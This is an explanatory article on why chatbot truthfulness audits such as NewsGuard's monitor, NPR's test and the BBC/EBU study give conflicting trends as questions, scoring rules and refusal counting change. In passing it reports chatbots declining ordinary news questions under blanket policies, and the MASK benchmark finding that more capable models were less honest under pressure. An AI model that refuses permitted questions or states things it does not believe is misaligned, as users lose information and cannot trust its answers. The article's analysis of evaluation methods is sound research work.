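# Comparing AI truthfulness across model versions when the test itself changes

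## What a repeated truthfulness audit measures

In a truthfulness audit, an organisation asks AI systems a set of questions and scores whether the answers state or repeat falsehoods. The usual result is a false-claim rate, the share of all responses that do so. Some organisations repeat the audit and report whether chatbots are getting better or worse. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims online, does this every few months. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, built *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) on an earlier BBC study, partly to find out whether AI assistants had improved.

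*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, September 2025) reports a false-claim rate across ten leading chatbots of 18% in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, so the two tests used different hoaxes. The rates alone therefore don't show whether the chatbots became worse at telling fact from falsehood or the later hoaxes were harder to detect. The chatbots could even have improved, if the later hoaxes were much harder.

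### From claims to a percentage

For each round of NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts first choose ten claims from the company's catalogue of provably false claims, covering politics, health, international affairs, and companies and brands. The June 2025 edition drew on that month's news about the Israel-Iran war, the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers, a US budget bill and Moldova's coming elections (NewsGuard, 2025). A later round needs other claims, and the amount of reliable reporting available on the day of the test may differ. That difference matters a great deal for a chatbot that searches the web. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often where questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. NPR, the US broadcaster, reports his finding in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign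 propaganda* (2026), its account of a test it ran with NewsGuard in July 2026.

The auditor then turns each claim into prompts. NewsGuard writes three per claim: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a "malign actor" prompt meant to produce misinformation. Ten claims make 30 prompts for each chatbot. The NPR test also had 30 prompts, but it used 15 false narratives, with one neutral and one leading question for each and no malign prompts. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The mix of prompt types can change the score substantially. If a chatbot repeats falsehoods in 10% of its answers to neutral prompts, 30% to leading ones and 65% to malign ones, its overall rate is 35% with all three types in equal numbers and 20% without the malign prompts.

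An audit's results also depend on how the product is queried, because one product name can cover many systems. NewsGuard lists subscription tier, location, language and earlier conversation among the things that alter a response, besides developers' updates. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, queried Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT through their APIs, the channels software developers use, and counted 39 major errors in five months. OpenAI replied that this was not the typical consumer ChatGPT experience. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims on a retest. Full Fact's fact checks were online by then, which may explain part of the difference.

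Auditors need a rule for scoring answers that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. NewsGuard's analysts sort responses into debunks, non-responses and misinformation, and they count a response as misinformation if it repeats the claim with only a caveat urging caution. NPR's journalists checked whether the opening of a response was right, whether the body accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing at any point, and whether the conclusion was correct. A response had to pass all three checks to count as a debunk, and about three-quarters did. Responses that passed only some of the checks counted as failures. Meta AI repeated an invented magazine report about Ukrainian soldiers in France and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunk, though a more lenient rater might have. Auditors also score refusals differently.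 *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark built around common misconceptions, treats "No comment" as truthful, while NewsGuard adds non-responses to false claims to get what it calls the fail rate. Even under the same written rule, raters differ in severity, meaning how readily they mark a response as false.

Finally, the auditor averages the responses from all the chatbots. Ten chatbots given 30 prompts each produce 300 responses, which usually count equally in the published figure. The list of chatbots can change between rounds. NewsGuard averaged eleven in its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and ten a month later. If ten chatbots average 30% and an eleventh with a rate of 60% is added, the average rises to almost 33% even though no chatbot has changed.

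The audit measures truthfulness, which is whether a system's statements are true. *Truthful AI* (2021) formally distinguishes this from honesty, which is whether the system says what it represents as true. A chatbot that accepts a hoax from a web page as true and repeats it is honest but untruthful. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty separately from factual accuracy by comparing what models said under pressure with what they said when asked neutrally. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A trend in one is therefore poor evidence about the other, and a rising false-claim rate does not show that chatbots lie more.

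### Three things "got worse" can mean

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) opened by reporting that the rate at which chatbots spread false information had doubled in a year. Readers can interpret this claim in at least three ways, each of which needs different evidence.

Readers may take a lower score in a repeated audit to mean that the systems do worse on the same questions under the same conditions. To show this, an auditor needs both versions of a system, identical prompts and settings, and an unchanged scoring rule. A chatbot that searches the web must also have access to the same information, which is the hardest condition to meet. Full Fact put its questions to the models just before publishing each fact check and again afterwards. Every model that had first taken a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window for a real one got it right the second time. The most likely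 explanation is that the web now held a page with the answer, and in several other cases the models cited Full Fact's articles. Asking an old question a year later will therefore tend to favour the newer version. Testing both versions on the same day gives a cleaner comparison, if the old one is still available. If it isn't, frequent repetition helps somewhat, because a sudden change in a daily series is easier to date, and so to explain, than a gap between two rounds a year apart. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a team put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and scored the repeated responses to 22 of them by hand.

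A different claim is that the systems do worse on current news. This can be true of a chatbot that has not changed, if hoaxes become more convincing or spread further ahead of fact-checkers. Testing the claim requires a fresh sample of claims in each round, drawn by the same rule from the same kind of pool and large enough to represent the falsehoods circulating at the time, with the prompt mix and scoring held fixed. The questions need not be equally hard in each round, because their difficulty is part of what the claim is about. NewsGuard's design is best suited to this claim, which is worth testing because people who ask about breaking news encounter current hoaxes. But in 2025 NewsGuard summarized its results by saying that AI tools' rate of failure at "distinguishing facts from falsehoods" had nearly doubled, which sounds like a claim about skill that fresh questions alone cannot support.

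The last reading is that users encounter more falsehoods. That depends on how many people use the systems and what they type, as well as on how often the answers are wrong. *Truthful AI* treats any average falsehood rate as a rate over some distribution of inputs, which must match real use for the rate to describe it. Google's complaint that the queries in the NPR test were "rare" is a fair objection to claims about users' exposure, but a weak one to claims about how chatbots handle current propaganda. Real people no doubt write leading and malign prompts, as NewsGuard says in defense of using them, but that does not show that each kind makes up a third of what people write.

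Measuring exposure would require a representative sample of real conversations and figures on usage. The sample may need to be large. If a system states a negligent falsehood on one input in a thousand, for example, an evaluator needs at least thousands of inputs, according to *Truthful AI*. Exposure can also rise while systems improve. If news questions double from 1,000 to 2,000 while the false-claim rate falls from 20% to 15%, false answers rise from 200 to 300. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* put the share of respondents who use AI chatbots for news at 10% and growing, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

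### Ability, difficulty and the logit

When people say that AI got worse, most mean that it does worse on the same questions. Two percentages from different question sets support that claim the least. A simple model from test theory shows exactly why.

It uses a scale called the logit. If a system avoids falsehood with probability p, the odds are p/(1−p), and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A probability of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is about 1, 88% about 2 and 95% about 3. The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each system an ability and each question a difficulty on this one scale. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, state it in its simplest form, which for a truthfulness audit reads:

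P(no falsehood) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here "ability" means a system's tendency to avoid falsehoods, and "difficulty" means how hard it is to answer a question without repeating one. A refusal counts as avoiding a falsehood. When a system's ability is one logit above a question's difficulty, it avoids falsehoods 73% of the time. On a question one logit harder, the same system does so 50% of the time, so its false-claim rate nearly doubles, from 27% to 50%, without any change in the system.

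| Case | Ability | Difficulty | P(no falsehood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1.0 | 0.0 | 73% |
| Weaker system, same questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50% |
| Same system, harder questions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Better system, much harder questions | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |

The probability depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. Adding the same number to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so responses from a single round, however many, cannot determine the two separately. Analysts therefore set the scale by convention. Cong and colleagues, who used the model to study AI systems as graders of students' answers, set the average ability and the average difficulty to zero within each dataset. This does not affect comparisons between systems within a dataset. But if analysts apply it separately to two audit rounds with nothing in common, the average chatbot will have an ability of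 zero in both, even if average ability changed between them.

Under the crude assumption that all questions in the NewsGuard comparison are equally hard and all chatbots equally able, the rise in the false-claim rate corresponds to about 0.9 logits. Either hoaxes that much harder or chatbots that much weaker would account for the whole rise.

Another drawback of percentage points is that the size of a drop depends on the starting level. A system that loses one logit drops 23 points if it began at 73%, but only 7 if it began at 95%. Two audits could therefore show very different declines for the same loss of ability because one used easier questions.

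By the same algebra, when two systems answer the same question, its difficulty cancels out of the difference between their logits, leaving only the difference in ability. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses this to compare how well models do in different languages, assuming that a question keeps its difficulty in translation. An analyst can make similar use of questions or systems shared between rounds. Equating, the adjustment of scores from different question sets to make them comparable, starts from that kind of overlap.

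### When a test measures the same thing twice

The overlap helps only if the shared questions still work as they did. This condition, called measurement invariance, requires a test to relate to the trait it measures in the same way in every group or round under comparison. Two equally truthful systems, one from each round, should therefore have the same chance of passing any given question. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the formal version, which William Meredith proposed in 1993. Once the level of the trait is known, a test-taker's group should provide no further information about the scores to expect.

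An audit can easily violate invariance. A hoax that was new in one round may have been widely debunked by the next, so a system no more truthful than before now passes. A developer may also have trained a model on the published questions. The mix of topics can cause problems too. Sühr and colleagues use the example of MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions with 303 in chemistry and 1,763 in law. Extra training on law raises a model's average score, but it would be odd to call this an increase in general intelligence. They conclude that invariance cannot be taken for granted even between two language models. Similarly, a chatbot whose developer had worked only on health hoaxes would look more truthful in a round with many health claims. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends the Rasch model for cases like these, in which two systems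 have similar overall scores but fail on different groups of questions. Invariance also has to hold for the scoring. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) require an instrument to work the same way whichever raters use it.

Psychometrics, the science of test scores, was the first field to face the problem of comparing results from different tests. An exam board that reuses last year's paper gives an advantage to candidates who have seen it, so the board writes a new one. Universities and employers still compare grades from different years, and a candidate who sat a harder paper has a legitimate complaint. Testing bodies have worked on this for decades, and Sühr and colleagues point to the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* as a possible blueprint for AI evaluation, which has no widely adopted equivalent. Chatbot auditors face the same problem, with the added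 difficulty that the news keeps changing.

Truthfulness audits also have far fewer candidates than exams. An exam board can estimate the difficulty of a question from thousands of students, whereas a NewsGuard round has ten or eleven chatbots. Sühr and colleagues note that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from very few pre-trained ones, so testing more systems may add much less independent information than their number suggests.

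## What published trends report and how the counting rule changes them

NewsGuard launched its monitor in July 2024. It ran monthly at first and quarterly by January 2026. In an ordinary round, ten or eleven chatbots each get 30 prompts, and analysts score every response as a debunk, misinformation or a non-response. NewsGuard's example of a non-response is "I do not have enough context to make a judgment."

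In August 2024 the ten chatbots repeated the false claim in 18% of responses, gave a non-response in 31% and debunked the claim in 51%. A year later the figures were 35%, 0% and 65%. The headline was the rise in false claims, which NewsGuard attributed to a "structural tradeoff". The chatbots had gained live web search and stopped declining questions, and they now drew on a web that included unreliable sites, some of which Russian operations had seeded. In 2024, according to Axios, developers had programmed most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics. False claims rose by 17 points and debunks by 14 because the chatbots had stopped giving non-responses.

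### The scores round by round

NewsGuard names each edition after its month, as in *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024). For the first edition, in July, NewsGuard (2024) also published the counts: 90 responses with misinformation, 88 non-responses and 122 debunks, out of 300. The *September 2024*, *October 2024*, *November 2024*, *December 2024*, *March 2025* and *April 2025* editions give the same breakdown in percentages. The panel had grown to eleven chatbots by March 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives only a false-claim rate of "more than 28%".

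| Round | Chatbots | False claims | Non-responses | Fail rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 | 30% | 29% | 59% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 49% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 10 | 18% | 20.3% | 38.3% | 23% |
| October 2024 | 10 | 24.7% | 21.7% | 46.3% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 10 | 26.7% | 17.7% | 44.3% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 10 | 40.3% | 21.7% | 62% | 51% |
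| March 2025 | 11 | 30.9% | 10.6% | 41.5% | 35% |
| April 2025 | 11 | 28.2% | 13.3% | 41.5% | 33% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28.5% | 11.5% | 40% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 25% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| January 2026 | 11 | over 28% | – | – | – |

The last column follows from the others: it is false claims divided by false claims plus debunks.

Two other rounds from 2025 don't belong in the series. NewsGuard's *January 2025* multilingual edition (2025) covered seven languages, with fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. For the *May 2025* edition, NewsGuard used claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites designed to influence AI models, and reported a fail rate of 24% for ten chatbots. Because the kind of claim had changed, plotting that rate between April's 41.5% and June's 40% would show a misleading sharp improvement and relapse. NewsGuard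 ran another general round in May 2026, but the public page of *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) lists the eleven chatbots without a score.

### Choosing the months

NewsGuard measured the rise from 18%, the lowest false-claim rate in the table. August and September 2024 both had that rate, and every round from October 2024 onwards was worse. The rate rose 17 points from August 2024 to August 2025, but only 5 points if the comparison starts one round earlier, in July 2024. From December 2024 to August 2025, it fell 5 points.

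The end point matters as much. The false-claim rate was 20% in July 2025, a third lower than in July 2024, so a one-year comparison ending that month would have shown a fall. Nearly all of the reported rise occurred between July and August 2025, when the rate increased by 15 points.

NewsGuard compared the same calendar month a year apart, in what it called an anniversary edition. That is a common way to report a trend, and it doesn't mean NewsGuard picked the months to get a result. But a comparison of two rounds can be distorted by anything unusual about either one, including chance and the month's news, and averages over more rounds are steadier. The mean false-claim rate rose about 2 points, from 26.3% across the six rounds of 2024 to 28.5% across the five rounds of 2025 in the table. Over the same two periods, the mean fail rate fell from 50% to 37%, and the mean error rate among answers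 fell from 34% to 31%. These averages show that the near doubling depends on the two months compared. They don't show that the chatbots stayed the same, because every round had new claims.

NewsGuard's commentary changed with the monthly figures. It called August 2024 an improvement, December 2024 a "strong decline" and March 2025 a plateau. In June 2025 McKenzie Sadeghi, its editor for AI and foreign influence, described a year of audits as "consistent". *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) used a starting rate of 31.75%, from an audit of Russian disinformation. Ten weeks later NewsGuard announced that the rate had nearly doubled from 18%. The August 2025 result would have been a rise of about 3 points from 31.75%.

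NewsGuard published its January 2026 figure, "more than 28%", in February. In May, The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) was still citing the earlier rise from 18% to 35%. The January figure is well above 18% and well below 35%, so it can support a claim of either a rise or a fall, depending on which earlier figure it is compared with.

Changes in the panel explain little of the increase. The same ten products appear in August 2024 and August 2025, although the models behind them had changed. NewsGuard lists ChatGPT-4 in the earlier round and ChatGPT-5 in the later one. The panel did change between July and August 2025, when NewsGuard left out the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. A rate of 20% across eleven chatbots is 66 false responses out of 330. If DeepSeek had produced none of them, the other ten would have had a rate of 66 out of 300,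 or 22%. If it had produced any, their rate would have been lower. Dropping DeepSeek can therefore account for at most 2 points of the 15-point increase.

### Three measures of the same responses

Changing the measure can reverse the trend even when the months compared stay the same. If F is the share of responses that repeat a falsehood and N is the share that are non-responses, then the false-claim rate is F, the fail rate is F + N, and the error rate among answers is F/(1 − N). When N is zero, as in August 2025, all three equal F, so the measures disagree about the trend only because they give different values for the baseline month.

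In August 2024, the chatbots gave false answers to 18% of prompts (F) and did not answer 31% (N), for a combined fail rate of 49%. Since they answered 69% of prompts, the error rate among answers was 26% (18/69).

| Comparison | False-claim rate | Fail rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to August 2025 | 18% → 35% | 49% → 35% | 26% → 35% |
| July 2024 to August 2025 | 30% → 35% | 59% → 35% | 42% → 35% |
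| July 2024 to July 2025 | 30% → 20% | 59% → 25% | 42% → 21% |
| December 2024 to June 2025 | 40% → 28% | 62% → 40% | 51% → 32% |

Between the two Augusts, the chatbots became much worse, clearly better or moderately worse, depending on the measure. The error rate among answers rose by about 0.4 on the logit scale, less than half as much as the false-claim rate. With July 2024 as the baseline, only the false-claim rate shows a decline.

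NewsGuard published both the false-claim rate and the fail rate but did not always distinguish between them. A 2025 press release has the subheading "average fail rate doubles", yet it also defines a "broader fail rate" that includes refusals and reports that this fell from 49% to 35% (NewsGuard, 2025). NewsGuard attributes the fall solely to the chatbots having cautiously declined to answer a year before. That is reasonable, though in August 2024 NewsGuard had itself presented a drop in the fail rate, from 59% to 49%, as an improvement. Its June 2025 report still gave "This Month's Fail Rate" at the top, but the anniversary edition led with a different measure.

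Reporters have also confused the measures. For September 2024, the non-response rate was 20.33% and the fail rate was 38.33%, but the US broadcaster VOA gave 38.33% as the non-response rate, nearly double the actual figure.

If the 2024 chatbots had answered every prompt, and had been wrong on the ones they declined as often as on the others (26% of the time), their false-claim rate would have been 26% instead of 18%. On that assumption, the end of refusals explains 8 of the 17 points in the rise from 18% to 35%, and more frequent errors among answers explain the other 9.

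The 26% assumption is doubtful, though, because a chatbot that declines when it doesn't know the answer will tend to decline the prompts it would have got wrong. If the 2024 chatbots would have repeated the falsehood on 55% of the prompts they declined, their overall rate would already have been 35% (18 + 0.55 × 31), and the end of refusals would explain the whole rise. The 26% assumption looks more sensible if they declined political questions regardless of what they knew, and the published totals are compatible with either case.

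The Decoder, a technology news site, reported scores for individual chatbots from the August 2025 edition. Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated falsehoods in 46.67% of responses a year later. Because it declined no prompts in either month, all three measures rose from 0% to about 47%. Mistral's false-claim rate stayed at 36.67%, which The Decoder described as no improvement, and Claude's stayed at 10%. No chatbot declined any prompts in August 2025, so if Mistral or Claude declined even one a year earlier, its fail rate and its error rate among answers both fell while its false-claim rate stayed the same.

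A steady fail rate can also hide a change. NewsGuard reported identical fail rates of 41.51% for March and April 2025 and concluded that there had been no overall progress. But false responses fell from 102 to 93, while non-responses rose from 35 to 44. This is progress only if declining to answer is better than giving a false answer. The shift is too small to support much of a conclusion about the chatbots, but the fail rate would also miss a large shift of this kind because it counts both as failures.

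### When a refusal should count as a failure

NewsGuard argues that refusals should count as failures because people come to chatbots for information. On a page describing its monthly audits, it calls a chatbot that avoids news prompts "an incomplete product". In its August 2025 report, quoted by The Decoder, it says the early strategy of refusing "created the illusion of safety but left users in the dark." A person who asks whether a rumour is true and gets no answer may go on believing it. Also, if refusals didn't count as failures, a chatbot could get a perfect false-claim rate by declining every prompt.

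A false answer usually does more harm than no answer, because someone who receives a confident falsehood may stop looking, while someone who receives a refusal knows that the question is still open. NewsGuard appears to agree, since it told readers in 2025 that "eschewing caution has had a real cost," as Axios reported. In the first hours of a news event there may be no reliable reporting, and "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" is then correct. NewsGuard counts that response in the same category as "I cannot provide an answer to this question", which may reflect a blanket policy of avoiding politics. An auditor could record these two behaviours separately.

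Declining is a good response to a malign prompt, such as a request for a news article that presents a hoax as fact, and most developers would want it. But NewsGuard's monitor counts a bare refusal toward the fail rate. NewsGuard does not publish refusals by prompt type, but if the August 2024 refusals were spread evenly across the three types, counting the malign third as successes would lower that month's fail rate from 49% to about 39%. The improvement to August 2025 would then be about 4 points instead of 14.

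One way to handle the disagreement is to give a refusal a weight w between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as bad as a false claim. The score is then F + wN, where F is the false-claim rate and N is the refusal rate. Setting w to 0 gives the false-claim rate, and setting it to 1 gives the fail rate. The score is 18 + 31w for August 2024 and 35 for August 2025 at any weight. The break-even weight is about 0.55, and the later results are worse if w is below that. With July 2024 as the baseline, the break-even weight is 0.17.

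Some comparisons come out the same way at every weight. False claims (F) and non-responses (N) both fell from July 2024 to July 2025, and again from December 2024 to June 2025, so both periods show an improvement whatever the value of w. If F and N moved in the same direction in a published trend, how refusals are counted affects only the size of the change.

The weight given to non-answers affects rankings as well as trends. When DeepSeek became popular in January 2025, NewsGuard gave it the prompts from the December 2024 round. Wang, Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *DeepSeek Debuts with 83 Percent ‘Fail Rate’*, reported that it repeated false claims 30% of the time, gave non-answers 53% of the time and debunked the claim 17% of the time. Its fail rate, which counts both false claims and non-answers, was 83%, against an average of 62% for the ten chatbots already in the panel. That tied it for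 tenth place out of eleven, even though it repeated false claims less often than the panel's average of 40%. Among the prompts it did answer, it was wrong 64% of the time, against 51% for the panel, so it repeated fewer false claims only because it answered less often. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek was tested some weeks after the panel, when more debunks may have been online, which should have helped it.

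### Categories that changed between audits

NewsGuard has changed how it scores refusals and caveats. In June 2024, a month before the monitor began, it tested the same ten products on 19 false narratives from a Russian network of fake local news sites. Sadeghi (2024), in *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims*, sorted the responses into "Misinformation", "Repeats with Caution" and "No Misinformation", the last of which combined debunks with refusals. Of 570 responses, 152 repeated the narrative outright, 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, and 389 contained no misinformation. A reader who saw only these categories would count 68% of responses as satisfactory, including the refusals.

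Sadeghi also reported that the 389 responses consisted of 144 refusals and 245 debunks, so the audit can be rescored by the monitor's rules. Counting caveated and outright false responses together gives a false-claim rate of 31.75%. Refusals count as non-responses, at 25%, which brings the fail rate to 57%. The error rate among answers is 42%, the same as in the July 2024 round. The June and July results were therefore very similar by a common rule, but without the breakdown a reader might have compared June's 32% with July's 59% and concluded that performance had collapsed. The headline figure would have been 27% if Sadeghi had left out the caveated responses.

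A later audit went back to treating refusal as success. In February 2026, NewsGuard tested three voice assistants on 20 false claims, with three prompts for each. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini Live repeated false claims in 14 of 60 responses and OpenAI's ChatGPT Voice in 13 of 60. Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time, often explaining why the claim was false, and received a "0 percent fail rate". The audit still had a non-response category, but it left non-responses out of the fail rate. Under the monitor's definition, any refusal without an explanation would have raised that rate. The audit's definition of false information also mentions only claims repeated "authoritatively", while the monitor's includes those repeated with a caveat.

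NPR used two standards in one test. Its debunk rate of about three-quarters leaves out "muddled" responses, which passed only some of its checks. To compare chatbots with search engines, it counted as failures only responses that did not challenge the narrative at all. Each standard suits its purpose, because a page of search results cannot give a muddled answer in the way a chatbot can. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses had given useful context and links. This objection is stronger against the strict standard used for the debunk rate than against the lenient one.

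NPR's fail rate of about 25% in July 2026 is not directly comparable with NewsGuard's 35% in August 2025. NPR tested six chatbots, used no malign prompts, included only narratives that foreign states had spread, and applied the stricter definition of a debunk. Some of these differences would lower the rate and others would raise it, and nobody has measured by how much.

### A hallucination rate with another denominator

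Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including those in which the model declined to answer. It measures how often a model that fails to give the right answer guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know. It differs from an ordinary error rate because it leaves out correct answers.

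The hallucination rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and declined questions. A model that answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 5 wrong and never declines has a rate of 5 out of 5, or 100%. A model that answers 40 correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 30 out of 60, or 50%, although it gives six times as many wrong answers. If the second model then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 30 out of 40, or 75%, although it gives no more wrong answers than before.

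The same formula gives strange results for NewsGuard's data if debunks count as correct answers. The rate is 18 divided by 49, or 37%, for August 2024 and 35 divided by 35, or 100%, for August 2025. The 2025 rate would have been 100% even if the chatbots had repeated only one false claim. So comparing a hallucination rate of, say, 50% on AA-Omniscience with a false-claim rate of 35% in NewsGuard's monitor cannot show which setting produces more falsehoods. Even with a common denominator, the tests would differ in content, since AA-Omniscience asks for facts and NewsGuard tests reactions to hoaxes. Unlike a false-claim rate, the AA-Omniscience figure does indicate whether a model tends to hold back when it lacks the answer.

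### The BBC and EBU result

While NewsGuard reported a decline, the BBC and the EBU reported an improvement. In February 2025 the BBC published a study of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Journalists found significant issues in 51% of the responses. In October the EBU and the BBC published a larger follow-up study with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, and the figure in the BBC's part was 37%.

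The overall figure in the October study was 45%. Comparing that with the original 51% would suggest a much smaller improvement, but the authors warn that the results from many publishers are not directly comparable with those of the first study. They therefore make what they call a BBC-to-BBC comparison. This avoids mixing in other languages and other publishers' raters, which is more care than most reports of AI trends take.

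The comparison does not hold everything else fixed. The four assistants had the same names in both rounds, but the EBU notes that "this time" the researchers used the free versions, to match what most users see. If the first round used any paid versions, switching to free ones would probably have made an improvement less likely, so the switch is not an obvious explanation for the result. At least some of the questions also changed. The later study used 30 core questions, selected to suit many countries, and two of them covered events that took place after the BBC had published its first study: the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and the way Donald Trump calculated his tariffs. Journalists from each participating organisation rated the responses, but the same newsroom can still rate more harshly in one round than in another.

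The choice of questions could matter a lot. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of responses to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. A few more simple factual questions in one round would change the average noticeably. With 30 questions put to four assistants, each broadcaster had only 120 responses, so chance could also affect the results.

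Refusals strongly affect the results in NewsGuard's series but hardly matter here. The EBU excluded them from its percentages, so its measure resembles an error rate among answers. But assistants declined only 3% of questions in the first BBC round and 0.5% across the whole later study. Counting every refusal as a failure at those rates would raise the 51% in the BBC comparison to about 52% and leave the 37% at about 37%.

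The definition of an issue matters much more. Raters judged each response on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context, and a response counted if it had a significant issue in any of these. In the later study, 45% of all responses had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least one issue when minor ones were included. Only 20% had a significant accuracy issue. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its responses, largely because 72% had significant sourcing issues, and a response can be true without citing anything to support it. The fall from 51% to 37% is therefore evidence that the responses improved by journalistic standards, but it could have happened with no change in the share that were false.

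NewsGuard's figures conflict less with the two broadcasting studies than the headlines suggest, because they also show an improvement over roughly the period those studies cover. NewsGuard's last English-language round before the BBC published its first study was in December 2024. The EBU study's responses date from late May and early June 2025, before the August round that produced NewsGuard's 35%. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the false-claim rate in NewsGuard's series fell from 40% to 28%, the fail rate from 62% to 40%, and the error rate among answers from 51% to 32%.

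## How much change chance alone can produce

If NewsGuard had run its August 2025 audit twice, with the same ten chatbots but two different sets of ten current hoaxes, the two false-claim rates would almost certainly have differed. The possible size of that difference matters for any claim about a trend, including the reported rise from 18% to 35%.

### Claims, wordings and answers

Chance affects a round's score in three ways. Analysts pick ten claims out of many in circulation, and another ten might have been easier or harder. They write prompts for each claim, and slightly different wording might have produced a different response. Chatbots also randomise their output, so they can debunk a hoax on one try and repeat it on the next, even when the prompt is the same. Raters' judgments also vary, but the calculations here leave that out.

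*Stochastic lies*, an early study by Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024), measured how much chatbots' answers vary at random. In October 2023, four people each entered the same 28 prompts about Russian disinformation on the war in Ukraine into Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat. They used a new chat for every prompt and the same university network, which gave 336 responses. Two coders compared these with answers that specialists in Russian disinformation had set beforehand. Bard fully matched the specialists in 73% of responses, Perplexity in 64% and Bing Chat in 56%. But two runs of the same chatbot differed in accuracy on as few as 3% of prompts (one pair of Perplexity runs) and as many as 53% (one pair of Bing Chat runs). One Bard run rejected the claim that Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas, while another called it a realistic possibility. The models behind all three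 products have since changed, so these figures are historical.

The disagreement between two runs can be used to estimate the random error in a score. If each response is rated either false or not false, and the runs disagree on a share d of n prompts, the random error has a standard deviation of about √(d/(2n)). When d is 30%, that is 7 percentage points for one chatbot on 30 prompts and about 2 points for the average of ten chatbots.

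All three sources fit into one formula, a simplified version of one that Messing (2026) gives in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. For k claims, w wordings per claim, c chatbots and n repeats of each prompt:

variance of the score ≈ C/k + W/(kw) + A/(kwcn)

C is the variance between claims, W is the variance between wordings of the same claim, and A is the remaining variance between individual responses. More repeats reduce only the part of the A term that comes from random answers. More chatbots also reduce the part that comes from one chatbot's particular weakness on one hoax. More wordings reduce both the W and A terms. Only more claims reduce C/k.

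NewsGuard's score can change from one round to the next because of how analysts word the prompts for each claim. VOA reported that around 70% of repeated falsehoods came from "bad actor" prompts, but this difference between prompt styles doesn't add to the noise, because "bad actor" prompts make up a third of every ordinary round.

Messing's results suggest that repeating questions is usually a poor use of money when the aim is to estimate an average score. On MMLU, a design that asked every question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of one that spent the same budget mainly on new questions.

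### From 300 responses to about 31

A standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the average score over endless repetitions of the test. If each response is false with probability p, its variance is p(1−p), and the mean of N independent responses has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/N). For 300 responses, this is 2.2 points at a rate of 18% and 2.8 points at 35%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.5 points. Dividing the 17-point rise by this standard error gives a ratio, called z, of 4.8. By convention, a change is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96, and a value of 4.8 would almost rule out chance.

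But the 300 responses are not independent, because each claim accounts for 30 of them. In June 2025 NewsGuard asked eleven chatbots whether flight data showed that China had sent cargo planes with military aid to Iran. The data did not show this, but *The Telegraph* and an Australian news site had published the story, and six of the eleven chatbots repeated it as fact. Chatbots that search the same web find the same bad reports, so when one fails on a claim, others are more likely to fail on it too.

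Let r be the correlation between two responses to the same claim, and m the number of responses per claim. The variance of the sum of those m responses has m terms of p(1−p), one for each response, and m(m−1) terms of r·p(1−p), one for each ordered pair. The total is m·p(1−p) multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)r

This factor is called the design effect. Dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent responses that would be equally precise. If m is 30 and r is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7. The 300 responses are then only as precise as about 31 independent ones, and z falls from 4.8 to 4.8/√9.7, or about 1.5.

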